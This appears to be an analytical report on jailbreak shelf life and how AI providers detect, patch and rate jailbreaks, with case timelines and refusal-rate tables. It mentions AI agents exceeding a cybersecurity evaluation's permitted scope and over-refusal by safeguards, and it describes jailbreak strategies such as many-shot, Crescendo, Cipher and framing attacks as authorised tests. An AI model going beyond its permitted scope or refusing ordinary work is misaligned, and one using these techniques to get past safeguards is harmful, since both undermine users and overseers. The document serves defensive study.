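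Keeping the same judge doesn't fully solve the problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can vary between models and between attacks, and results in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this happens in practice. On answers that people had labelled, the benchmark's automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates it would have flagged at least 37.9% of any set of answers, but it flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbroken requests in the benchmark itself, so its error rates there must have been different.

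### Changes the provider makes for other reasons

When the attack success rate falls after a silent update, the cause may be a patch, a new system prompt, or a change in how the provider runs the model. Other changes are obvious. Maple and colleagues selected ten systems on a hosting service and lost two of them shortly afterwards, when the service changed its offering.

Even ordinary retraining can end a jailbreak by accident. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results for 3,212 prompts on a group of twelve models. Only 151 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 215 (6.7%) worked no more than one time in ten on any. The other 2,846 met neither condition. A jailbreak saved because it worked on one version may therefore fail on the next, even if the developer trained both in the same way. Such a retraining run counts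 as a patch, but it is little evidence of how quickly the provider responds to jailbreaks.

If the old snapshot is still available, a researcher can replay the stored prompts on both versions on the same day, with the same system prompt, number of tries and judge. Any drop in success rate on the old version since the original test comes from the test conditions or from filters around the model, and only the additional drop on the new version comes from the new model. After a silent update, the old version may no longer be available for comparison.

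### Dating the failure

Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak on 1 December. It has an ASR of 80% in a test on 10 January and 5% in the next test, on 10 July. If shelf life ends when ASR falls below 50%, this jailbreak's shelf life is between 40 and 221 days. If a patch deployed on 12 January caused the drop, using the July date would overstate the shelf life by 179 days. Statisticians call this interval censoring, which means that the event is known only to have happened between two observations. Release notes may narrow the range, but only if the provider announces the change that caused the drop.

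*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) shows how wide such gaps can be. The researchers took web pages that contained instructions planted for AI systems to read in October 2025, and checked archived copies from about three, six and twelve months earlier. If the instructions appeared in the three-month copy but not the six-month one, someone had added them at some point in the three months between. The researchers couldn't tell how long the instructions would stay up after October. Their figures describe how long the text was online, not how long it worked.

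Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, can make use of incomplete records like these. For jailbreaks, the time studied would be the shelf life. The survival function S(t) is the share of jailbreaks that last longer than t. A standard estimate of it, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, is

S(t) = product, over each failure time tᵢ up to t, of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

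where nᵢ is the number of jailbreaks still working and under observation just before tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that fail then.

For example, researchers might test ten jailbreaks every three months. Two have failed by the three-month test. The provider then shuts down the model snapshot that three of the others ran on, and two of the remaining five have failed by the six-month test. The estimated share that survives past six months is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 2/5), or 48%. Dropping the three jailbreaks cut off by the shutdown would give 43%, and counting them as survivors would give 60%. An attacker would count them as failures, since the jailbreak is lost either way, which gives 30%.

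The usual formula works in the example because all the jailbreaks are tested on the same schedule. If each jailbreak has its own irregular test dates, researchers need a version of the method designed for interval censoring. They also have to decide when a jailbreak counts as expired, since more than half of the prompts in the date experiment failed at least once and most of those worked again on another date. Requiring several failures under different conditions would avoid counting such prompts as expired.

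Failures also tend to come in groups. The GPT-3.5 results suggest that one version change can disable dozens of prompts at once, so tracking 55 prompts through a single change provides closer to one independent observation than 55. Confidence intervals that assume independent failures would be much too narrow. A more informative analysis would estimate the hazard (the chance that a working jailbreak fails in the next period) separately for periods with and without a new version.

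Late collection biases the estimate in the other direction. If researchers start an archive in June, they may miss jailbreaks that appeared in March and stopped working in April, which would make the average shelf life look too long. To correct for this, they would have to count each jailbreak as under observation only from the day they first tested it.

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) applied these methods to attacks on language models, but measured time in attempts instead of days. He sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small models, repeating each request word for word until the model complied or had resisted ten times. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini complied with 52% of the requests within ten tries, Llama 3.2 with 10% and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 7%. The requests that succeeded on Qwen 3 took a median of six tries. These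 results help estimate an attacker's cost per successful use on a given day, but they don't show whether the same request would still work a month later.

### What old attacks can show about a new model

A model that resists every attack in an archive won't necessarily resist new ones. Archived attacks are often public, so developers may have trained the model against them, and attackers usually optimised them for other models.

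The MLCommons benchmark is subject to the second limit and tries to reduce the first. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models with known types of jailbreak and developed no new ones. They kept the exact prompts secret, partly so that developers couldn't tune their models to them. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbroken ones, a gap of 7.57 points. An earlier version found a gap of 19.8 points. The group warns against reading the difference as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. Among the three smaller models in the new test, the gap was still about 21 points.

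Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbroken requests than to plain ones. They may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to read disguised answers. The models may also have recognised the wording of known jailbreaks and refused whatever came with it, much as GPT-3.5 refused to add one and one in Shen's test. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, and only robustness would give much reason to expect the models to resist a new attack.

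An attacker who cares about one model can also tune an attack to it. Maple and colleagues chose their attack settings using three models meant to be separate from those in the test, but accidentally tested one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, as well. They warn that this may have inflated its measured gap. A determined attacker would tune the attack to the target, so the benchmark probably understates the risk from such an attacker for the other tested models. Measuring that risk requires running a search against the current model, as Takemoto did on each GPT-3.5 snapshot.

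## What do developers change to stop a known jailbreak?

A developer who learns of a working jailbreak can block its wording, retrain the safeguard classifier, retrain the model or replace the model. The table lists these changes from fastest to slowest. The times are rough, and the first is an estimate.

| Change | Time needed | What it usually stops | What often still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block strings or patterns | Hours | Exact strings and close copies | Reworded versions |
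| Retrain the safeguard classifier | A day to a week | Templates, and techniques that resemble known ones | Attacks unlike the training examples |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Known prompts and some templates | Automated methods, run again |
| Replace the model | Until the next release | Most old strings, often by accident | Techniques that the new model understands as well or better |

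The first two changes don't alter the model, so a jailbreak that a filter stops would still work on the same model without the filter.

### Blocking strings and patterns

A filter can search a request for an exact string or for a pattern, such as two phrases close together. Programmers write such patterns as regular expressions. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an expression for each known jailbreak. If the expression missed the jailbreak or matched a harmless prompt, their software sent it back to Claude for revision, up to five times. After seeing one example of each of six attack strategies, this filter cut the ASR more than 15-fold on new prompts that used the same strategies, but it did much worse on altered versions of those strategies.

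Filters like this block specific strings and the closest copies of a template. Attackers can respond by rewording their prompts, as they could with the community prompts that GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot refused.

Filters rarely get in the way of ordinary users. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two filters that look only at the surface of the text, and neither blocked any of 100 harmless prompts. The model refused 8% of those prompts with or without a filter. With only 100 prompts tested, the true rate at which each filter blocks harmless prompts could still be as high as about 3%.

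Adding a warning to the model's instructions is about as quick but can reduce the model's usefulness much more. In the same test, a prompt that primed the model to refuse raised the share of harmless requests left unanswered from 8% to 39%.

### Training a classifier from one example

A provider that has just noticed a jailbreak may have only one example, while attackers can write hundreds of variants. Peng's group therefore showed Llama 3.1 70B a working jailbreak and asked it to copy the strategy for a different harmful request, up to 1,000 times per strategy. They call this jailbreak proliferation. They then used both the original and the imitations to adapt the defence.

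Of the six strategies, PAIR and ReNeLLM build a new prompt for each request. Skeleton Key asks the model to relax its rules, many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of compliance, Crescendo escalates over several turns, and Cipher encodes the request. The group also altered each strategy, for example by changing the encoding or the scenario around the request, and gave the defences no examples of the altered versions in advance. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2, a Meta model, screened requests to each target, classifying them as safe or unsafe.

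The group compared five defences, all of which used the imitations:

- regular expressions, as described above;
- fine-tuning Llama Guard 2 on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts;
- a simple statistical classifier that works on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning;
- showing Llama Guard 2 the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new request, without retraining it;
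- adding a short text, written by a language model, to every user's message to remind the target model of its principles.

Fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions. An attack that had worked on 60% of requests would then work on about 0.25%. An altered version that had worked equally well would work on about 4%, so an attacker who sent 25 requests with it could still expect about one answer.

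Most of the improvement came from the imitation jailbreaks. Without them, the fine-tuned classifier let through 12% of attacks on average across both test sets, and with the full 1,000 per strategy it let through 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the imitations helped less.

All five defences refused more harmless requests than before on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Fine-tuning increased refusals the least, partly because the group reset the classifier's threshold after training to keep its refusal rate unchanged. The harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that collection, and its refusal rate on other traffic could be higher.

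Of these tests, the one on altered versions comes closest to showing that a technique can be stopped, because the classifier had to recognise an idea in a form it hadn't seen. But the researchers chose the alterations in advance, and nobody studied the retrained classifier and then looked for a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system responds may find ways to exploit it.

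The paper also describes when rapid response would work in practice. The provider has to find a jailbreak before malicious users do much with it, which depends on monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and most discoverers being well-meaning. The provider then has to test and deploy a fix quickly, and the defence has to generalise to attackers who change their methods. Each failure also has to do limited harm. A patch can interrupt misuse that takes many exchanges over days or weeks, but it comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. The benchmark itself assumes that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and it measures speed by the number of examples needed, not in hours.

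### Classifiers lose accuracy too

A classifier that nobody updates gradually misses more jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later because the attacks had changed.

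They then retrained the detector every week without any new human labels. Each week, the current version classified the new prompts, and the next version trained on those classifications as if they were correct. Over the whole period, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, and having a person label every prompt would have done no better.

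The method needs enough human-labelled data at the start. With a full month of it, retraining once a month worked as well as retraining once a week. With only one week of it, and with 0.3% of harmless prompts allowed to be flagged, monthly retraining caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% for a detector that never changed.

The detector's task was probably easier than it would be on a live service. The group assumed that attackers don't know about the detector and don't adapt to it. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, drawn at random with weights based on users' votes and each combined with a different harmful request, so the retrained detector had often already been trained on the same exploit.

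Jailbreaks make up about one in six prompts in the dataset, far more than on a real service. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a detector with the reported accuracy would correctly flag 997 jailbreaks in ten million requests and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Retraining on those labels would mostly teach it to block harmless text, so a provider would need a much stricter threshold or human checks.

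The detector did badly on attacks unlike its training data. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of those with GCG suffixes and 10% of those from AutoDAN, neither of which appeared in that data. A second system looks for harmful answers, separates the suspected exploit from the request, and tests the exploit on ten other harmful requests. It caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts. It also wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, which is too many for automatic blocking, but analysts could use it to find new jailbreaks and add them to the detector's training data.

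Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, found that a small classifier can recognise kinds of human-written jailbreak it was not trained on. They left out five kinds from training, one at a time, and tested the classifier on the missing kind. It missed none of the prompts in two kinds, 4% in two others, and 8% of those that made ethical appeals, the kind least like the rest. Most of the prompts came from the collection Shen's group assembled, so the kinds probably share a lot of wording. The test also excluded strings of random-looking characters, which Piet's detector mostly missed.

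### A retrained classifier within a day

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a classifier that screens other companies' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the fast retraining loop the company runs on live traffic. When the classifier misses a new kind of attack, staff confirm the problem and collect at least 30 examples. AI agents then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training prompts, check them, and retrain the classifier.

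This takes 16 hours, or 24 when the new version needs a corrective stage, and about two of those hours are staff time. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These are the company's own figures. They exclude the time before anyone noticed the attack, and probably the review before release, so the full response takes longer.

Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further human help. The threats included jailbreak techniques and harmful subjects that the classifier didn't cover. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate the training prompts are weak in such languages, so the agents couldn't produce good examples. Sangfor's staff took over after two failed attempts. A provider may be slower to fix jailbreaks in languages that its own tools handle poorly.

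The group tested three of the fixes on published attacks that used the same techniques but were not used in training. It measured accuracy by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones. Between the first version and the last, F1 rose from 74.8 to 94.0 on attacks rewritten in classical Chinese, from 82.2 to 97.1 on DeepInception, and from 71.5 to 92.4 on requests disguised as mathematics. This is fairly good evidence that the classifier learned each technique and not only Sangfor's examples of it. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not cover attacks spread over several turns.

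Each round retrains the classifier from the same base model on the data from all earlier rounds. This preserves old fixes while adding new ones, and it lets Sangfor discard a bad version completely. Staff still have to confirm each threat, a step Sangfor kept to make it harder for attackers to feed misleading data into the process.

### Changing what the classifier can see

More training examples can't fix a classifier that doesn't receive the information it needs. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, screened requests and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two classes of attack got through these classifiers in further testing. The team replaced the separate request classifier with one that checks the answer together with the request, which blocks some disguises that depend on the two being screened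 separately.

To compare designs, the group paid testers to seek detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The group counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the first design and two in 226,000 on the new one. Four attacks on the first design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work, while the only one to do so on the new design took 100 hours.

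The new classifier needed 50% more computation, so the group added a smaller first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe, a small classifier that uses numbers the protected model already computes while writing its answer. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system needs 3.5% of the computation that the 2025 design used.

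Testers found one serious vulnerability in the latest version after about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, and none of their attacks answered all eight questions in enough detail. One success is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If the latest version had been as weak as the first, testers would have expected three or four successes in that many attempts, but they would have found one or none about one time in nine. The group also changed the questions and payments between some tests, which makes the versions harder to compare. Paid testers found no attack that answered all eight questions on the intermediate version, which had two stages but no probe, but experts working outside the payment scheme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

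A classifier can also make the jailbreaks that still get past it less useful. Two attacks that evaded the first design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, while guessing would score about 25%. Attackers who use such jailbreaks may get poor answers, although the gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

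Google researchers reached a more cautious conclusion about probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes used far less compute than language models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. But probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and the paper only partly addresses jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations.

### Retraining or replacing the model

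Developers can also train the model to refuse a known jailbreak. Hawkins and colleagues think this takes an extremely large amount of computation and expect it to work mainly on readable prompts the developer already knows. Ming and colleagues point out that once a prompt gets past refusal training, only a separate classifier can stop the answer.

A model retrained to refuse a known jailbreak does so wherever someone runs that version, whereas a separate filter protects only the services that use it. Developers who publish their models for download have little choice but to retrain them, since they can't make users install a filter.

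As the Llama results showed, new versions stop fixed prompts far more reliably than they stop automated methods. Replacing the model often disables old prompts even when the developer hasn't trained against them, but an upgrade can also make an old technique work again, as it did for requests in Zulu.

Replacing a model can also make the classifiers around it flag too many or too few prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on public models, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model without changing the probe or the threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. In one test it fell by at least half, which means the probe had become more permissive than intended.

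The usual accuracy check would have missed this because the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, even though the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold brought the rate back to 1% in all nine first-phase tests, with no new labels. A provider that controls both the model and the probe can do this at every release. Shire and Kim assumed that it wouldn't, so their results show how much damage a missed recalibration can do, but not how often providers miss one.

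### What the fixes cost other users

Published rates of wrongly refused requests range from below 0.1% to 86%. Much of the difference comes from which requests researchers tested. OR-Bench is a public collection of harmless requests that look harmful, while production traffic is mostly ordinary questions that don't look harmful.

| Safeguard | Harmless requests used | Share refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
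| None, or a surface filter | 100 test prompts | 8% | *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* |
| Separate classifier model | 100 test prompts | 26% | *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* |
| Separate classifier model | 400 from OR-Bench | 35% | *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* |
| Prompt that primes refusal | 100 test prompts | 39% | *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* |
| Prompt that primes refusal | 400 from OR-Bench | 86% | *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* |
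| Sangfor's first classifier | Role-play prompts | 66.9% | Ming and colleagues |
| The same, retrained on role-play | Role-play prompts | 1.7% | Ming and colleagues |
| Anthropic's first design | Production traffic | 0.073% | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic's latest version | Production traffic | 0.050% | Cunningham and colleagues |

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* includes the model's own refusals in its figures, so the separate classifier accounts for about 18 points of the 26% reported on the test prompts.

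Sangfor's role-play results show that a patch can reduce wrong refusals. The first classifier caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but only by treating role-play itself as suspicious. The training data for the fix included both harmless and harmful role-play prompts. The retrained classifier caught slightly more of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked far fewer harmless ones.

Cunningham and colleagues give two refusal rates for Anthropic's first design, 0.38% from the 2025 paper and 0.073% from their own comparison, which used a threshold they set themselves. The latest version's 0.050% is a modest improvement on the lower figure, and two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, 0.05% means 5,000 wrong refusals and 0.38% means 38,000.

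When a threat is urgent, developers sometimes accept more wrong refusals and reduce them later. Anthropic said a new classifier on Claude Fable 5 would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It also launched the model with a deliberately broad biology classifier so that people could use the model while the company worked on a more precise classifier. Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who expected more false positives as the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats, but the spokesperson was discussing a restriction on AI development work, not a jailbreak.

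Developers may therefore be able to patch quickly by blocking too much, then spend weeks narrowing the block. Overblocking mostly affects users who work near the blocked subject, such as security engineers and biologists, because they send far more borderline requests than the average user. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) adds that overblocking gives attackers another target. Attackers who can't get a harmful answer from a guarded system may still be able to make it refuse ordinary requests.

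## How quickly do fixes arrive, and where do they not reach?

Few public accounts of a jailbreak give the date the provider fixed it. The two with the clearest dates show only that the provider responded within 45 days to a ChatGPT jailbreak in the winter of 2024–25, and within 19 days to one against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Sangfor retrains its classifier on a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, so building a fix probably takes up only a small part of a provider's response time. Providers probably spend the rest confirming the report, deciding whether the behaviour needs fixing, and testing the fix.

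### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and, on the afternoon of 12 June, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

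The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company also says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them very strong, but it gives no figure from the researchers for this technique.

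Customers went without the model for the 19 days between its suspension and return, but that period is a poor guide to how long a fix ordinarily takes, because nobody outside Anthropic could use the jailbreak after 12 June. The public service was exposed for about three days. The return also depended on the government's decision, and the classifier may have been ready well before 1 July. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would, as a general rule, stop nearly all new releases.

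The jailbreak may have given attackers nothing new, even before the fix. In Anthropic's tests of other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Techzine, a technology news site, agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but said it knew little about the specifics.

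Those comparisons show that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but they don't show what the same technique would have produced for someone who pointed Fable 5 at harder targets for a month. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the evidence for this comes mostly from its own review. The government's side is harder to judge because, according to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the security concern.

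SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a separate jailbreak soon after Fable 5's launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real one. If a provider doesn't accept that there is anything to fix, there is no starting date from which to measure its response time.

### Fixes without retests

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that collects reports of security flaws and passes them to vendors, has published notes on several jailbreaks. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes "Time Bandit", a jailbreak that exploited the model's confusion about historical periods. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note on 30 January 2025, by which time OpenAI had mitigated the problem. The note gives no date for the fix, but it came within 45 days of the notification.

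When CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the user's message for violating its policies and then still answered it, several times in a row. One part of the system had detected the attack without blocking the answer. In its statement, OpenAI thanked the reporter but didn't describe what it had changed, and CERT/CC's note includes no test of the service after the fix.

On 6 March 2025, 35 days after the first note came out, CERT/CC began notifying companies about two more jailbreaks, one that the same reporter, Dave Kuszmar, called "Inception" and one from Jacob Liddle. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists services from eight companies as vulnerable to the first and seven as vulnerable to the second, with almost the same wording in each case. Kuszmar thus had another jailbreak after his earlier one was fixed on ChatGPT, though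 he may have found "Inception" before that fix.

The companies got different amounts of warning before CERT/CC published its note on 25 April. Five got notice on 6 March (50 days ahead), Meta on 18 March (38 days) and X on 8 April (17 days). According to the note, various vendors changed their services, but the only vendor statement it reproduces is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections. An attacker reading the note in late April could not have told which of the eight services the jailbreak still worked on.

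HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, published the "Policy Puppetry" jailbreak in April 2025. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI* that a single unmodified prompt worked on almost all major models, including Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. The article doesn't say when any vendor learned of the jailbreak or fixed it, so it can't be used to estimate how long the jailbreak kept working. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones, and if the prompt failed on those, that would not show that anyone had deliberately patched it.

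The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found jailbreaks while working directly with developers. Its testers took six hours to build a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem in the system it received, so it is not known whether the updates stopped the jailbreak.

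The same happened repeatedly before the release of GPT-5.6. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's safety report, reports that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long, multi-step tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones it received. That AISI kept finding jailbreaks suggests each fix blocked particular attacks but didn't stop the evaluators from finding others.

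OpenAI also reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on one chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI later searched the released GPT-5.6 Sol and found none, but it combined publicly documented techniques, so its result is weak evidence about what testers as skilled as AISI's could find.

According to OpenAI, AISI reported on 3 August 2026 that AI agents had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity evaluation that began on 25 July. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events, and another developer's models accounted for the rest. The report concerns how the agents behaved during an assigned task, so it doesn't describe a new jailbreak or show how quickly a developer responded to one.

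The table compares six of these cases. A dash means that the source gives no date.

| Jailbreak | Provider notified | Fix | Test after the fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit, ChatGPT | 16 Dec 2024 | By 30 Jan 2025 | None reported | CERT/CC |
| Inception and a second jailbreak, up to eight companies | 6 Mar to 8 Apr 2025 | Some services changed by late April | None reported | CERT/CC |
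| Policy Puppetry, most major models | – | – | None reported | Tangermann |
| Universal jailbreak, GPT-5.5 | – | Several updates | AISI could not verify | The Decoder |
| Universal jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 | Before launch | Before launch | OpenAI's own work | Penligent |
| Amazon's technique, Fable 5 | By 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026, after withdrawal | Over 99% blocked, by Anthropic's count | Anthropic |

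### Reporting a jailbreak or keeping it

Users may have a jailbreak for months before the provider learns of it. Bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, mainly shorten that period. They can also shorten the time the provider then takes to respond, because a report usually includes a working example, and Peng's group needed only one example per strategy to train a classifier that blocked most new attacks of the same kind.

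When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks for review. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms one of the most severe jailbreaks, but the promise doesn't include a deadline for a complete fix. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to research jailbreaks, and concedes that this policy has real drawbacks with customers.

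Private reporting makes shelf life harder to measure. When CERT/CC published its note on Time Bandit, it reported that OpenAI had already mitigated the jailbreak. If the fix worked, Time Bandit's shelf life on ChatGPT was zero when counted from publication, even though it had worked when Kuszmar found it and when CERT/CC reproduced it. A dataset full of privately reported jailbreaks would therefore make providers look faster at fixing them than they are.

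Reporting a jailbreak doesn't always lead to a fix. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes a spring 2026 case in which the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack computer networks by presenting the attack as an authorised security test. LayerX told Anthropic, and the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped criminals, but also companies testing their own defences. When a jailbreak relies on a claim that many honest users also make, the provider may take a long time to decide whether to block it, and faster retraining won't shorten that delay.

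According to the same article, some people keep the jailbreaks they find private so that the company can't close them before they have used them. Users of the "Anarchy" prompts did this on Discord in 2023. A bounty gives such people a reason to report a jailbreak only if the bounty is worth more to them than private use. Bounties should work best on researchers who never meant to misuse the jailbreak and worst on criminals who already have a profitable use for it.

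Keeping jailbreaks private also biases the evidence, because researchers can only track those that somebody has shared. Sharing is one way a provider learns of a jailbreak, so a private one may last longer than a published one. It may still fail sooner than its owner expects, since a new model can stop a prompt from working even if the provider has never seen it.

### A severity rating that changes with other tools

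A provider with several open reports has to decide which to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November 2026, is meant to help with that for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws in ordinary software. Kumari gives its four criteria, and Tom's Hardware describes the ends of each scale:

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
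|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target only | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

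The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, within limits set by the capability score. Publishing a jailbreak raises its ease of discovery to the maximum, while the later release of better tools lowers its capability gain. The same prompt can therefore become more serious in the week someone posts it and less serious over the following year, without any patch.

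In July 2026, before the draft appeared, Anthropic proposed a similar scale with five levels, from informational to critical. It illustrated the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

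A jailbreak's score reflects this obsolescence only if somebody rates the jailbreak again. Until then, a level assigned in 2026 stays on file. The two ends of the capability scale also seem to overlap for an old model. If a jailbreak fully unlocks a model that has fallen behind free tools, it fits the description of 3 because it matches the unguarded model, and the description of 0 because it adds nothing beyond those tools. Scoring it 0 would be consistent with the purpose of the baseline.

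Expected repair time isn't one of the Forum's four criteria, but Anthropic's version allows reviewers to raise a rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. A confidential report can also keep the discoverability score at zero on Anthropic's scale, which gives researchers and providers a reason to delay publication. A jailbreak kept secret from the provider gets no rating.

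0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for generative AI, uses a different measure from the Forum's. Its score is ten times a weighted sum of the share of vendors affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of harmful subjects the technique covers (30%) and the average fidelity of the answers (30%). In its example, a technique that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. If one vendor then patched it, leaving two vendors and five models affected, the score would fall to 6.15. Patches can lower the score, but it doesn't account for better alternatives elsewhere. A jailbreak that works everywhere but is useless to attackers could rank high on 0DIN's scale and at the bottom of the Forum's.

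### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a safer successor but can't change the copies people already have. A jailbreak that works on such a copy keeps working as long as someone runs that copy under the same conditions. Zahran and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they replayed their stored Llama prompts with nothing changed and got identical answers.

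Drawing on testing at AISI, Davies (2025) estimated in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. His figure compares effort at one time and doesn't measure how long any jailbreak lasts. Recent results for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, also show a wide gap. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

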